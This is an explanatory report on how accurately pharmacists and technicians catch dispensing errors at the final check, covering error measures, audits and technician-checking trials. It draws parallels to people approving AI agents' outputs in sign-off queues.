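# Final human checks on high-volume machine output: error rates in pharmacies and what they imply for approving the work of AI agents

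## The pharmacist's final check and how its accuracy is measured

The final check, which pharmacists also call product verification, is the last stage of preparing a medicine. Someone compares the filled medicine with the prescription and the label before the patient gets it. The check is meant to catch earlier mistakes, such as a technician taking the neighbouring box from the shelf, miscounting, or putting one patient's label on another patient's bottle. Researchers have counted these mistakes for decades, including the ones the check misses. James, Barlow and colleagues (2009), in *Incidence, type and causes of dispensing errors*, searched the literature back to 1966 and found 60 papers on the subject, most of them from the United States and Britain.

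People now do a similar check on the work of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, such as editing files or sending messages. When a person must approve each output or proposed action before it takes effect, the waiting items form a sign-off queue. In both pharmacies and sign-off queues, a producer (a technician, a robot or an agent) turns an instruction into an item, some items do not match the instruction, and a person has a short time to decide whether to release each one. The error measures defined below therefore apply to both. However, a pharmacist has a written prescription and a picture of the right tablet to compare with, while a person approving an agent's work may have no reference answer.

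### From prescription to release

A pharmacist who receives a prescription for 30 tablets of bisoprolol 2.5 mg, a heart medicine, has to judge whether it suits the patient. This is called order verification. The Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Pharmacy Practice* chapter, in force since January 2021, lists what this review covers, including known allergies, a reasonable dose for the patient's age, interactions with other drugs and duplicate treatment. None of these items concerns the tablets themselves. A correctly filled bottle can still hold a drug that the patient should not have been given, and the final check in the narrow sense will not reveal this.

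Staff then type the prescription into a computer, which prints a label, and someone fills the bottle. In the five community pharmacies that *The Hidden Role of Community Pharmacy Technicians in Ensuring Patient Safety* describes, a filling technician took the medicine from a shelf or a dispensing robot, counted it, labelled the bottle and compared the count with the printed prescription. The technician then passed everything to the pharmacist in a coloured bin. The bin's colour could indicate, for example, that the patient was waiting in the shop, and each pharmacy had its own colour code.

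Pharmacy "robots" automate quite different amounts of the work. *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems* (Takase, Masumoto and colleagues, 2022) reports on a hospital in Kobe where the machine brings the right storage bin to a slot, a person picks out the medicine, and a camera or a scale confirms the quantity. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) describes a mail-order pharmacy where the machine does more. It counts the pills into a vial, labels the vial, photographs the contents and caps it.

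For the final check, the technician lays out the prescription, the labelled container and the stock bottle that the tablets came from. Kendall Hunt's textbook section *The Pharmacist's Final Check* says the stock bottle must be there so the pharmacist can check the source and its National Drug Code, the number that identifies a drug product in the United States. The Alberta College of Pharmacy says the drug name, dosage form, strength, manufacturer and quantity must agree with the prescription, and the label must be accurate and complete. The comparison should also include the patient's name on the label, because the label ties the medicine to a patient.

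Pharmacists do much of this check by eye. In focus groups for *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* (Zheng, Rowell and colleagues, 2023), eight pharmacists described opening the vial and comparing the tablets inside with their memory of the reference tablet's colour, shape, size and marking. Some errors are hard to see this way. Takase and colleagues give bisoprolol 0.625 mg in place of 2.5 mg as an example of a wrong-strength error, where the name on the box is right and only the number differs.

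When Lester and colleagues had 30 American pharmacists compare photographs of filled vials with reference images, the average decision took between about 5 and 9 seconds with AI advice on the screen. A check at the bench probably takes longer, because pharmacists also check the label and paperwork and get interrupted. Lester and colleagues cite estimates that pharmacists spend 30% to 48% of their time verifying medicines, and that the average community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022. For one pharmacist working 40 hours a week, that is between 35 seconds and a minute per prescription. This figure is rough because it combines estimates from different studies.

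The law usually requires a final check. Nobody in the pharmacy looks at the medicine again afterwards, and a wrong medicine can put a patient in hospital or kill them. According to Kendall Hunt, the pharmacist who initials the label assumes legal responsibility for the prescription, although technicians have also been held responsible for negligent mistakes. In Wisconsin, the pharmacy's record must identify the person responsible for each part of the check. Under the wording current in August 2024, the Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Final check* rule allows a specially qualified technician or an automated system, instead of a pharmacist, to verify the label and the product. The code's rule on *Automated technology product verification* limits automated verification to medicines that authorised staff will administer in an institution. In every case the record names a person, which helps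 assign responsibility but doesn't show how closely that person looked.

### The measures, and a checker who approves everything

The filling-error rate, *p*, is the share of items that are wrong when they reach the checker. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those wrong items that the checker catches, so the miss rate is 1 − *d*. The escaped-error rate, which is the share of all items that leave with an error, is *p*(1 − *d*). Most trials of technicians report checking accuracy, the share of checked items that are correct afterwards. This equals 1 − *p*(1 − *d*), provided that staff correct whatever the checker sends back.

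Suppose 40 of 1,000 items are wrong and the checker catches 80% of those errors. The checker stops 32 and lets 8 through, so the escaped-error rate is 0.8% and checking accuracy is 99.2%. The same work can be reported as "missed one error in five" or "more than 99% accurate".

| Measure | Formula | In the example | What researchers must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling-error rate | *p* | 40 in 1,000 (4%) | The true state of the items before the check |
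| Detection rate | *d* | 32 in 40 (80%) | Both the errors caught and the errors missed |
| Escaped-error rate | *p*(1 − *d*) | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | The true state of the items after the check |
| Checking accuracy | 1 − *p*(1 − *d*) | 992 in 1,000 (99.2%) | The same as for the escaped-error rate |
| False-rejection rate | *f* | depends on *f* | Whether each rejected item was really wrong |

False rejections, correct items that the checker sends back, do no direct harm to patients but take up time. In the experiment by Lester and colleagues, pharmacists working without AI advice rejected 81.2% of the wrong fills and 5.4% of the correct ones. At a 5.4% rejection rate, the 960 correct items in the example would produce about 52 false rejections, against 32 wrong items caught, so most of the bottles sent back would be correct. The false rejection rate in a working pharmacy is probably lower, because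 about a quarter of the fills in the experiment were wrong, which gave the pharmacists good reason to be suspicious. Lester and colleagues also report that 91.3% of all decisions made without AI advice were right. That figure combines missed errors and false rejections, so it is not comparable with checking accuracy.

If only one item in 1,000 is wrong, a checker who approves everything without looking has a detection rate of zero but a checking accuracy of 99.9%, because 999 items leave correct. That is higher than the 99.2% of the checker who stopped 32 of the 40 errors, and higher than the 99.8% that the Wisconsin Administrative Code requires of technicians who want to qualify. When 40 items in 1,000 are wrong, a checker has to catch 39 of them to reach 99.9%.

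If the checker never turns a correct item into a wrong one, checking accuracy (*A*) cannot fall below 1 − *p*, where *p* is the filling-error rate. Any accuracy above that level comes from errors the checker caught. A reader who knows *A* but not *p* can therefore learn very little about the checker's performance. If a study gives both, the reader can calculate the detection rate as *d* = (*A* − (1 − *p*)) / *p*. With an accuracy of 99.2% and a filling-error rate of 4%, the detection rate is (0.992 − 0.96) / 0.04, or 80%.

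Studies define dispensing errors and calculate their rates in different ways. James and colleagues found eight terms and 21 definitions in use. Of the 45 papers that reported an error rate, only eight clearly explained the calculation. Some researchers divided by items, others by prescriptions or by doses, and a bottle with both a wrong strength and wrong directions could count as one error or two. In one hospital study, "filling error" meant an error that the pharmacist caught during verification, which is *pd*, or 32 in the example, whereas this report's definition gives 40. Several other studies used "dispensing error" only for mistakes discovered after the medicine had left the pharmacy, which would be 8 at most. Pharmacy Times (2003) uses "checking error rate" for the percentage of errors that a check misses. That rate is 20% in the example, while the complement of checking accuracy,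 which the phrase seems to describe, is 0.8%.

### What a study has to observe

A pharmacy's own log of caught errors gives only *pd*. If the number in the log falls, staff may be filling prescriptions more carefully or the checker may be catching less, and the log does not show which. To measure *p*, researchers need someone to examine the items before the final check, or to examine all of them afterwards and add the errors the checker missed to those the checker caught.

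Errors that escape the final check are hard to measure because the checker did not see them. Many researchers have relied on incident reports, which depend on somebody noticing the mistake later and writing it down. James and colleagues cite a comparison at one mail-service pharmacy in which observers found 16 errors among 3,337 prescriptions, while incident reports for the same prescriptions showed none. The comparison lasted only five days, but incident reports missed errors that observers found, as one would expect. Observers can also overlook errors, and staff may work differently while someone is watching.

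Before the robots arrived at the Kobe hospital, pharmacists filled 158,548 medication orders by hand and another pharmacist checked each one. The checkers caught 324 errors, and ward staff or patients later noticed 24 more. Dividing 324 by 348 gives an apparent detection rate, *d*, of 93%. But nobody re-examined the dispensed medicines. If another 100 errors had gone unnoticed, the true rate would have been 72%. So the 93% is best read as an upper limit, assuming that the pharmacists recorded every error they caught.

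A second check finds some of the errors that the first one missed, but not all of them. In *Evaluation of community pharmacy tech-check-tech as a strategy for practice advancement* (Fleagle Miller, Cesarz and Rough, 2018), a trained technician checked each filled prescription, sent back those judged wrong, and passed the rest to a pharmacist, who recorded any errors the technician had approved. This method counts errors that either person caught but not those that both missed, so the technician's measured detection rate is again too high. The pharmacist also didn't recheck the prescriptions that the technician sent back, so counting false rejections would require checking those separately.

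Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown errors by planting their own. They then know how many wrong items went in and can calculate the share that were detected. But James and colleagues point out that invented errors may not resemble the range that occurs naturally, and that working conditions in a test may differ from those on an ordinary day.

Planting errors also lets researchers estimate the detection rate precisely from fewer items. The precision depends on how many wrong items the checker faced, and correct items add nothing to it. If a checker catches 32 of 40 wrong items, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 92%. Without planted errors, if one item in 1,000 is wrong, researchers have to audit about 40,000 items to get even that much precision.

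### When two checks multiply

How much a second checker lowers the escaped-error rate depends on whether the two checkers tend to miss the same errors. If each misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so one or two of the 40 wrong items escape instead of eight. Independence means that the second checker is no more likely than usual to miss an error that the first missed. If the misses are not independent, the first checker's 20% must be multiplied by the second checker's miss rate on the errors the first missed, which can be much higher than 20%.

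The share of errors that both checkers miss will often be higher than 4%, because some errors are harder for everybody. The pharmacists who spoke to Zheng and colleagues complained of pills alike in size and shape, and of similar imprints across strengths. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are look-alikes, and each checker misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the look-alikes. The average miss rate is still 20%, but two checkers working separately both miss 0.25% of the easy errors and 12.25% of the look-alikes, which is 6.25% overall. In general, for two equally good checkers, the joint miss rate is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across errors, here 0.04 + 0.0225. In the extreme case, 8 of the 40 errors are invisible to everyone and the other 32 are obvious, so each checker still catches 80%, but the second catches nothing that the first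 missed.

A second checker who knows that a trusted colleague has already approved an item may also check it less carefully. Errors are also rarer in the second check. Once staff have corrected the 32 errors found in the first, only 8 wrong items in 1,000 remain, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Rechecking one's own work is even less effective. Pharmacy Times reports a pharmacy simulation in which participants were significantly better at finding other people's mistakes than their own, and cites confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see, as a reason.

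Checks that fail in different ways are closer to independent, and together they can miss fewer errors than multiplying their separate miss rates would predict. A barcode scanner reads only the code on the package, so it will pass a correctly coded package with the wrong tablets inside. A pharmacist who opens the vial may notice the mistake. The scanner can also distinguish two nearly identical boxes that a tired pharmacist might confuse.

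## Audits of dispensed medicines: how many errors pass the check

In an audit, researchers re-examine medicines that pharmacy staff filled and checked during ordinary work, so the errors they find are real and occur at their natural frequency. But few audits have counted errors both before and after the final check, which is necessary to calculate the share of errors it catches.

### Two hospitals with counts on both sides of the check

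Cina, Gandhi, Churchill and colleagues (2006), in *How many hospital pharmacy medication dispensing errors go undetected?*, had observers follow the dispensing process in an American hospital for seven months. The counts here come from *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate*, a summary by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Technicians filled 140,755 doses, of which 5,075 (3.6%) contained errors. Pharmacists caught 4,016 of these (79%) at the routine check and approved the other 1,059, so 0.75% of all doses would have left the pharmacy with an error. Checking accuracy, the share of doses that were correct after the check, was 99.25%, but it would have been 96.4% with no check.

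A panel of physicians judged that 249 (23.5%) of the 1,059 errors the pharmacists missed could have harmed a patient. It rated 70 of these serious and 2 life-threatening. That is slightly more than one potentially harmful dose a day, and one serious or life-threatening error in roughly 2,000 doses. The panel rated 26 errors as potentially life-threatening, such as an adult-strength medicine sent to the intensive care unit for newborns. This count appears to include errors that the pharmacists caught. If so, they stopped 24 of the 26, or 92%. That is higher than the 79% they caught overall, but with so few errors the difference could be due to chance.

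The overall detection rate also hides differences between types of error. According to James and colleagues, 62% of the errors that the pharmacists caught were wrong quantities, while only 11% were wrong drugs and 10% wrong strengths. Among the potentially harmful errors that escaped, 36% were wrong drugs and 35% wrong strengths. So miscounts, which are rarely the most dangerous errors, weigh heavily in the 79%. For wrong drugs alone, the pharmacists caught 451 and missed about 90 that could have done harm. Their detection rate for wrong drugs was therefore at most 83%, and lower if some harmless wrong-drug errors escaped too. (James and colleagues print the study's two percentages the wrong way round, with 2.9% as the share that escaped, but their counts are right.)

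Cart fill, in which staff put together a set of medicines for each patient, had the highest rate of filling errors, at 6%. Restocking the automated dispensing cabinets, from which nurses take doses on the wards, had a lower rate of 4.2%, but it accounted for two-thirds of all doses, and so for roughly three-quarters of all filling errors. AHRQ's summary suggests that cart fill is error-prone because the medicines vary and are often unusual, and that restocking produces many errors because it is repetitive. These explanations are in tension, and the counts cannot test either. The counts also cover errors made before the check, so they don't show whether pharmacists missed a larger share in one process than in the other.

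*Frequency, types, and potential clinical significance of medication-dispensing errors*, by Bohand, Simon and colleagues, reports a somewhat higher detection rate at a French military hospital. Over two months in 2007, technicians filled 734 medication cassettes, each holding one patient's tablets for 24 hours. Pharmacists caught 155 errors, and ward nurses then caught 24 more, so the pharmacists missed 13.4% of the 179 errors found. Neither the pharmacists nor the nurses knew about the study, so it is unlikely to have made them more careful.

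However, the 24 errors are only those the nurses noticed. Bohand and colleagues cite earlier research in which nurses intercepted about a third of serious dispensing errors. If the nurses in the French hospital also caught a third, 72 errors got past the pharmacists, and the pharmacists' detection rate was 68% instead of 87%.

The French pharmacists also missed wrong doses more often than omissions. They missed 13 of the 57 known wrong doses (23%), such as a 10 mg tablet of the blood-pressure drug amlodipine in place of 5 mg, and 3 of the 54 known omissions (6%). An empty compartment is easier to see than a tablet of the wrong strength. Part of the difference may come from the nurses, who could also have found some kinds of error easier to spot.

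### Community pharmacies in the United States

Only the patient is left to notice a wrong medicine from a community pharmacy, whereas in a hospital a nurse may still notice it. For *Medication Dispensing Errors in Community Pharmacies* (2002), Flynn and colleagues sent observers to 50 pharmacies in six American cities between June 2000 and April 2001. About a quarter belonged to health systems, and the rest were chain or independent shops. In each pharmacy, the observers compared at least 100 filled prescriptions with the doctors' written orders.

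The preliminary results cover 5,784 prescriptions. The observers found 91 errors (1.57%) that remained after staff had finished, and saw staff correct another 74 (1.28%) before the medicine went out. Staff therefore caught 45% of the 165 known errors, far below the 79% in Cina's hospital.

The 45% only approximates the final check's detection rate. It includes mistakes that staff noticed at any point during filling, which overstates the check's effectiveness. The observers also inspected some prescriptions that were already waiting for collection when they arrived. They could find the remaining errors in these but could not have seen any earlier corrections, so the figure understates how many mistakes staff caught. The size of both effects is unknown, so the figure is only a rough indication that community pharmacies let through a larger share of mistakes.

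The final results, from 2003, showed 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions, or 1.7%. For new prescriptions, the rate was about 1 in 30, according to Pharmacy Times' *Prescription-Dispensing Accuracy* (2003). The most common errors were wrong information and instructions on the label, which often start when somebody types the prescription into the computer. A checker who compares the tablets with the label, but not the label with the prescription, will miss these errors. Flynn's team concluded that inspection was the weakest part of the process.

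Several national estimates rest on this one audit. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2017) calculated that a pharmacy filling 250 prescriptions a day makes about four errors daily, and that American pharmacies together make 64 million a year. Pharmacy Times repeats an estimate of 3.3 million *potentially important* errors a year, based on a rate of 1,115 per million prescriptions, which is equivalent to five errors in 4,481. With so few errors, chance alone gives this estimate a range of about 1 million to 8 million a year. The true error rate may also be higher than the audit found, because pharmacies that expected to do well were probably more willing to take part, and because staff learned of each error the observers found.

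Campbell, Patel and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of community pharmacy error rates in the USA*, pooled nine studies, including this one, and estimated an error rate of 1.5% (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 1.8%). Most of these studies counted errors in finished prescriptions, so the 1.5% is roughly the rate of errors that remain after the check, and it doesn't measure the share of errors the check catches.

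The confidence interval is also narrower than the studies justify. One study, a database search for mix-ups between drugs with similar names, supplied 1,420,091 of the 1,461,128 prescriptions but only 43 errors. That is a rate of 0.003%, although the article prints 0.00003%. Without that study, the pooled rate rises to 2.5%. Nearly all the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies, not chance.

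*Dispensing error rates in pharmacy* (Um, Clough and Tan, 2023), a newer worldwide meta-analysis, combined 62 studies, most of them from hospitals, and estimated an average error rate of 1.6%. The individual rates ranged from 0 to 33.3%, and some studies divided errors by items, others by doses or patients. Um and colleagues excluded studies that did not report "true dispensing errors", which suggests that they wanted to count errors that had left the pharmacy, but their subgroup analyses do not separate errors found before the check from those found after it. The closeness to the earlier average of 1.5% is probably a coincidence, because the underlying studies differ so much.

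In *Medication errors in community pharmacies* (2025), El Hajj, Asiri and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and judged that the definitions and denominators varied too much to give a global error rate. The American Public Health Association's policy statement *Improving Public Health by Advancing a Multicomponent Approach* (2025) describes the American data as limited, although outpatient pharmacies dispensed nearly 4.5 billion prescriptions in 2022.

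### Counts that depend on staff reports

British researchers have mostly relied on forms that pharmacy staff fill in. In the community pharmacies that James and colleagues reviewed, staff recorded errors caught before release in 0.22% to 0.48% of items. On incident forms, they recorded errors discovered after release in 0.04% to 0.99%. In two studies that counted both kinds, staff logged 247 errors caught before release and 39 discovered after it in one, and 280 and 50 in the other, so the check seemed to catch about 85% in each.

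One British team instead used an observer, who re-examined finished items at 11 pharmacies in England, mostly while they were waiting for collection, and found errors in 95 of 2,859 (3.32%). About two-thirds of these were minor. If 3.32% of items leave with an error and staff catch another 0.48%, the detection rate is about 13%, not 85%. The 13% is surely too low, because it combines data from different pharmacies and because staff don't log every error they catch. But it shows how much the 85% estimate depends on the assumption that errors that pass the check are later reported.

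The gap is wider in British hospitals, where the check caught errors in 0.11% to 2.7% of items, while errors reported after release affected 0.008% to 0.02%. In one teaching hospital, staff logged 130 errors at the final check among 4,849 items over two weeks. Over a year, 194,584 items led to 32 error reports from outside the pharmacy. Taken at face value, these rates mean that the check missed fewer than 1 error in 100. The pharmacists in Cina's hospital, where observers counted the errors, missed 1 in 5. British checkers may have been better, but a more than twentyfold difference is hard to believe.

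Logs of caught errors can also be unreliable, because staff don't always record what they catch. Alivio, Teoh and Mukadam (2025) report in *The road to safer dispensing* that staff at an Australian hospital recorded 106 errors at the final check among 38,781 items in 2023, or 0.27%. They recorded none among 3,383 items in March and 26 among 3,414 items in October. At a constant rate of 0.27%, a month of that size would have about nine errors, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 10,000. The difference between March and October is more likely due to a change in how staff recorded errors than to a large change in the work. Alivio and colleagues acknowledge that staff under-report.

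The same hospital's rate had been 0.91% in 2014/15. Alivio and colleagues suggest that barcode scanners and earlier screening of prescriptions may have contributed to the fall since then. That is plausible, but the staff may also have caught or recorded fewer errors.

| Audit | Who counted | Caught before release | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cina and colleagues, US hospital | Observers | 2.9% of doses | 0.75% of doses |
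| Bohand and colleagues, French hospital | Pharmacists, then nurses | 2.1% of doses | 0.33% of doses |
| Flynn and colleagues, 50 US pharmacies, preliminary | Observers | 1.28% of prescriptions | 1.57% of prescriptions |
| Campbell and colleagues, US community pharmacies, pooled | Mixed methods | No pooled rate | About 1.5% of prescriptions |
| James and colleagues, British community pharmacies | Staff, on forms | 0.22–0.48% of items | 0.04–0.99% of items |
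| James and colleagues, 11 English pharmacies | Observer | Not counted | 3.32% of items |
| James and colleagues, British hospitals | Staff, mostly on forms | 0.11–2.7% of items | 0.008–0.02% of items |
| Alivio and colleagues, Australian hospital | Staff, in a database | 0.27% of items | Not counted |

### How the counting method sets the result

Campbell and colleagues grouped the American studies by method and found pooled error rates of 0.1% where staff reported their own errors, 0.5% where researchers reviewed records, 1.8% where observers inspected the medicines and 37.1% where researchers posed as patients. The differences between methods were statistically significant, but differences by type or number of pharmacies were not.

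The last figure comes from two studies of 100 prescriptions each, and it does not mean that a third of all prescriptions are wrong. In the earlier study, from 1995, the researchers chose drugs that are easy to get wrong, including the blood thinner warfarin. Campbell and colleagues give that study's error rate as 55%, whereas James and colleagues give 24%, presumably because they counted different kinds of deviation. *Dispensing errors and counseling quality in 100 pharmacies* (Flynn, Barker and Berger, 2009), the later study, reports a rate of 22%. These tests measure how pharmacies handle difficult prescriptions, so their results shouldn't be averaged with error rates for ordinary ones.

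Error rates may differ between studies because of the methods used or the pharmacies studied. To isolate the effect of the method, Flynn, Barker, Pepper and colleagues (2002) applied three methods to the same 2,556 doses in 36 American hospitals and nursing facilities. Of the 457 confirmed errors, observers found 300, reviewers of patients' charts found 17, and incident reports revealed 1. The measured error rate for the same doses was therefore 11.7%, 0.7% or 0.04%, depending on the method.

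These were errors in giving medicines to patients, not in filling prescriptions, so the exact ratios don't apply to dispensing. A dose given two hours late leaves no trace unless somebody writes it down, whereas a wrong tablet stays in the bottle, where the patient or another pharmacist may notice it. Reports therefore probably capture a larger share of dispensing errors. The ranking of the methods does apply, because an observer doesn't depend on anyone else noticing the error. The comparison at the mail-service pharmacy, which did concern dispensing errors, fits this ranking.

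An organisation that relies on reports to count missed errors will therefore think its check is nearly perfect. Suppose staff log every error they catch, but only a share *r* of the errors they miss is ever reported. If the true detection rate is *d*, the organisation will calculate it as *d* / (*d* + *r*(1 − *d*)). If one in every 100 missed errors were reported, Cina's hospital would have counted 4,016 catches and about 11 misses, and concluded that its pharmacists caught 99.7% of errors. A pharmacy that caught only 45% would calculate 98.8%. The calculated rates are almost equal, although the first pharmacy misses a fifth of its errors and the second misses more than half. A sign-off queue would have the same problem if complaints were the only sign of a bad approval.

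Reports can also make a check look worse than it is, if people mainly report the errors that reached patients. Of 1,044 outpatient pharmacy errors reported to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, 56.2% had reached the patient. That percentage is not a miss rate either, because nobody knows how many caught errors went unreported, and because many of the reports concerned incorrect medication lists rather than filled bottles.

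### What the auditor misses, and why the checker missed it

Observation is the best of these methods, but in the 36 institutions the observers missed 157 of the 457 errors, or about a third. If the observers in Cina's hospital missed the same share of the errors that got past the pharmacists, the true number of escaped errors was about 1,600, not 1,059, and the pharmacists' detection rate was 71%. The observers probably did better, because inspecting a filled dose is easier than following a nurse's round. But James and colleagues note that none of the observational studies they reviewed had tested the observers' accuracy.

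A smaller bias in the other direction makes the measured rate of escaped errors somewhat too high. Observers in community pharmacies record errors and have them corrected before the patient arrives. They count all of these errors as escaped, but the pharmacist might have caught some of them when opening the bag to explain the medicine.

An audit also reveals little about why a checker approved a wrong item. For example, the record may show only that a pharmacist approved a 10 mg tablet instead of a 5 mg one. The pharmacist may have misread the number, looked only at the name, answered the phone halfway through the check or trusted a careful technician. Each cause would need a different remedy.

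Some audits also record working conditions that may affect how many errors staff catch. In the 50 American pharmacies, staff caught 55% of mistakes where they had bins to keep each patient's prescriptions together, and 35% where they did not. The bins may have helped by preventing mix-ups between patients' paperwork. But pharmacies with bins may also have been better organised in other ways, and an audit cannot separate the two explanations.

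Researchers usually study the causes by asking staff. *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies* (El Hajj, Robinson-Barella and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 studies, most of which used interviews, focus groups or observation. It groups the causes under the pharmacist, the pharmacy's physical environment, management and money, the social organisation of the work, and digital technology. Such accounts can suggest what to change, but they can't show how many missed errors each cause explains.

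In the British hospital studies that James and colleagues describe, researchers used interviews and written accounts to learn how errors had happened. Staff described picking the wrong strength from the shelf, or assuming that a dose was the same as last time. The final check had caught these errors, so the accounts explain why people fill prescriptions wrongly but not why a checker looks at a wrong item and approves it.

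## Technicians as checkers: what the accuracy trials show

Since at least 1978, hospitals have tested whether a trained technician can make the final check as well as a pharmacist. In most of these trials, the technicians let through about as many errors as the pharmacists, or fewer. California, Iowa and Wisconsin now allow technician checking under rules that followed local trials. But most of the trials report only checking accuracy, not the share of errors that the checkers caught.

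### How a programme works

In a check-technician programme, also called tech-check-tech or technician product verification, a technician takes over the final check, while a pharmacist still verifies the order.

The Wisconsin Administrative Code requires technicians who want to become checkers to have completed an accredited training course or 500 hours of experience in selecting, labelling and packaging medicines. Their training must include at least two simulated cases each of a wrong drug, a wrong strength and a wrong formulation. For validation, they then check at least 500 items over at least five days while a pharmacist re-examines every one. To qualify, they need an accuracy of 99.8%, which allows one mistake in 500. After that, a pharmacist audits at least 5% of each technician's checks. A technician whose accuracy over the past 12 months falls below 99.8%, or who has checked nothing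 for six months, must repeat the validation. Technicians may not check products that they filled themselves.

Other programmes set different tests. The British training body CPPE requires a log of 1,000 checked items and a final assessment. *Pharmacy Technician Unit Dose Certification Program* (Paluck, Thompson and Dumontet, 1995) describes a test at a psychiatric hospital in British Columbia. Candidates checked the medicines for six wards, and the pharmacy had planted three or four errors in each ward's supply. The Northland Association of Pharmacy Technicians' *Tech-Check-Tech Toolkit* (2021) includes a template for North Dakota that requires only 99% accuracy over five audits of 20 items. The auditor may be another technician. Later audits take place twice in the first year and then once a year.

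Pharmacists usually still check the items that are harder to verify or more dangerous to get wrong. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Technicians in Hospitals with Clinical Pharmacy Programs* (2006) lets technicians check ward stock and patients' doses, but a pharmacist must first check anything the hospital mixed or repackaged. Klammer and Ensom's *Pharmacy Technician Refill Checking* (1994) surveyed large Canadian hospitals. Of the 86 that replied, 16 let technicians check refills of single-dose packages, and 3 let them check individual chemotherapy products.

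Iowa relies more on machines. The Iowa Board of Pharmacy's rule, *Technology-Assisted Technician Product Verification Programs* (2025), requires a scanner that compares the code on the stock container with the code in the prescription system, and only a pharmacist may override a scanning error. The rule sets no numerical pass mark.

### The hospital trials

*Advancing Community Pharmacy Practice* (Andreski, Martin and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 1991 trial at three Minnesota hospitals by Woller and colleagues. Technicians with classroom and practical training checked carts of single doses that contained planted errors, with at least 99.94% accuracy. At most 6 doses in 10,000 were therefore wrong after the check, but the summary doesn't give the number of planted errors.

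The trial in Washington State gives a better idea of how well checkers detect errors. At three large hospitals, Ness, Sullivan and Stergachis (1994), in *Accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in identifying dispensing errors*, compared three months of checking by pharmacists with the next three months of checking by specially trained technicians. The investigators re-examined a sample of the doses in both periods. They found that pharmacists had missed 107 errors in 49,718 doses (0.22%) and technicians had missed 50 in 55,470 (0.09%). About 27 of the pharmacists' missed errors and 16 of the technicians' were potentially serious.

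Ness and colleagues also recorded the daily rate at which checkers caught errors, which was 0.0125 for pharmacists and 0.0119 for technicians. The abstract prints a percent sign after the first figure but not the second. If the figures were percentages, the pharmacists would have missed 17 errors for every one they caught, which is hardly believable. If they are proportions, the pharmacists caught errors in 1.25% of doses and missed them in 0.22%, a detection rate of about 85%, compared with about 93% for the technicians. Both estimates are somewhat too high if the investigators also overlooked errors. Still, the comparison is fairer than most because the same people looked for missed errors in both periods.

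*Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in checking unit dose medication* (Ambrose, Saya and colleagues, 2002) reports the trial that changed the law in California. The researchers first measured the accuracy of 29 pharmacists at two Los Angeles hospitals, then trained and certified technicians and followed them in daily work. The pharmacists' accuracy was 99.52% (95% confidence interval 99.44% to 99.58%) and the technicians' was 99.89% (99.87% to 99.90%). The pharmacists' error rate was more than four times the technicians', and as a group they would have failed the 99.8% test that the technicians had to pass. None of the 41 trainees failed the test, though two did not finish because they had resigned or moved to other work.

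In Vancouver, Klammer and Ensom found errors in 1.0% of 1,960 refills that pharmacists had checked and in 0.3% of 2,376 that a technician had checked. But one trained technician did all the technician checking in that comparison, so the result is weak evidence about technicians in general. Everyone also knew that the investigators were assessing their accuracy. For intravenous medicines, the error rate was 0.1% in both groups.

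Paluck and colleagues reported the highest accuracy, 99.99% for pharmacists and 99.98% for technicians. But they counted only errors that ward nurses happened to report, so these figures can't be compared with those from the other trials.

A more recent trial, *Assessment of technology-assisted technician verification of compounded intravenous sterile preparations versus pharmacist* (Abbasi and Franz, 2024), covered sterile products, such as infusions that a hospital pharmacy mixes itself. Two pharmacists checked each of 4,000 doses. Then a technician using verification technology checked another 4,000 before a pharmacist did. The first pharmacist's accuracy was 99.600% and the technicians' was 99.575%, which corresponds to 16 and 17 wrong doses approved. The technicians passed a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Checking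 also took less time with technicians. The technology may have contributed to both results, so the trial doesn't show how technicians would do without it.

### Community pharmacies in Iowa and Wisconsin

Iowa tested technician checking, for refills only, in seven community pharmacies for 18 months. According to the Iowa Pharmacy Association's *A Pharmacy Pilot or Demonstration Research Project for a New Practice Model* (2016), second checks found 15 errors in 5,565 refills checked by pharmacists (0.27%) and 33 in 5,950 checked by technicians (0.56%). Andreski and colleagues quote the later journal article, which gives the technicians' rate as 0.51%. More than half of the errors technicians missed concerned safety caps. Pharmacists missed two errors that threatened patients' safety and technicians missed four, too few for a useful comparison.

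The difference in total errors was not statistically significant, but the data are too imprecise to show that the two groups were equally accurate. A paired comparison of the seven pharmacies' error rates gives an average increase of 0.3 percentage points under technicians, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of 0.7 points to an increase of 1.3. The data are compatible with technicians leaving several times as many errors as pharmacists, and also with technicians leaving fewer. One pharmacy accounted for 22 of the 33 errors under technicians, and without it their error rate falls to 0.22%. That is encouraging for the other six, but the seventh is evidence of what can happen when a pharmacy struggles with a new way of working.

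Wisconsin's trial produced the largest difference in favour of technicians. Andreski and colleagues report that auditors found errors in 0.16% of the 12,891 prescriptions that pharmacists checked (about 21 errors) and 0.01% of the 27,447 that technicians checked (about 3). An earlier pilot at the University of Wisconsin's health system also favoured technicians, whose accuracy was 99.95% against 99.74% for pharmacists. However, Fleagle Miller and colleagues measured pharmacists' accuracy by direct observation and technicians' by a pharmacist's second check, so the difference in method may explain part of the gap.

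| Trial | Errors left by pharmacists | Errors left by technicians | Who looked for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ness and colleagues, Washington State | 0.22% of doses | 0.09% | Investigators |
| Klammer and Ensom, Vancouver, single-dose refills | 1.0% of refills | 0.3% | The investigator and pharmacy staff |
| Paluck and colleagues, British Columbia | 0.01% of packages | 0.02% | Ward nurses, through reports |
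| Ambrose and colleagues, California | 0.48% of doses | 0.11% | Auditors |
| Iowa Pharmacy Association | 0.27% of refills | 0.56% | A second checker |
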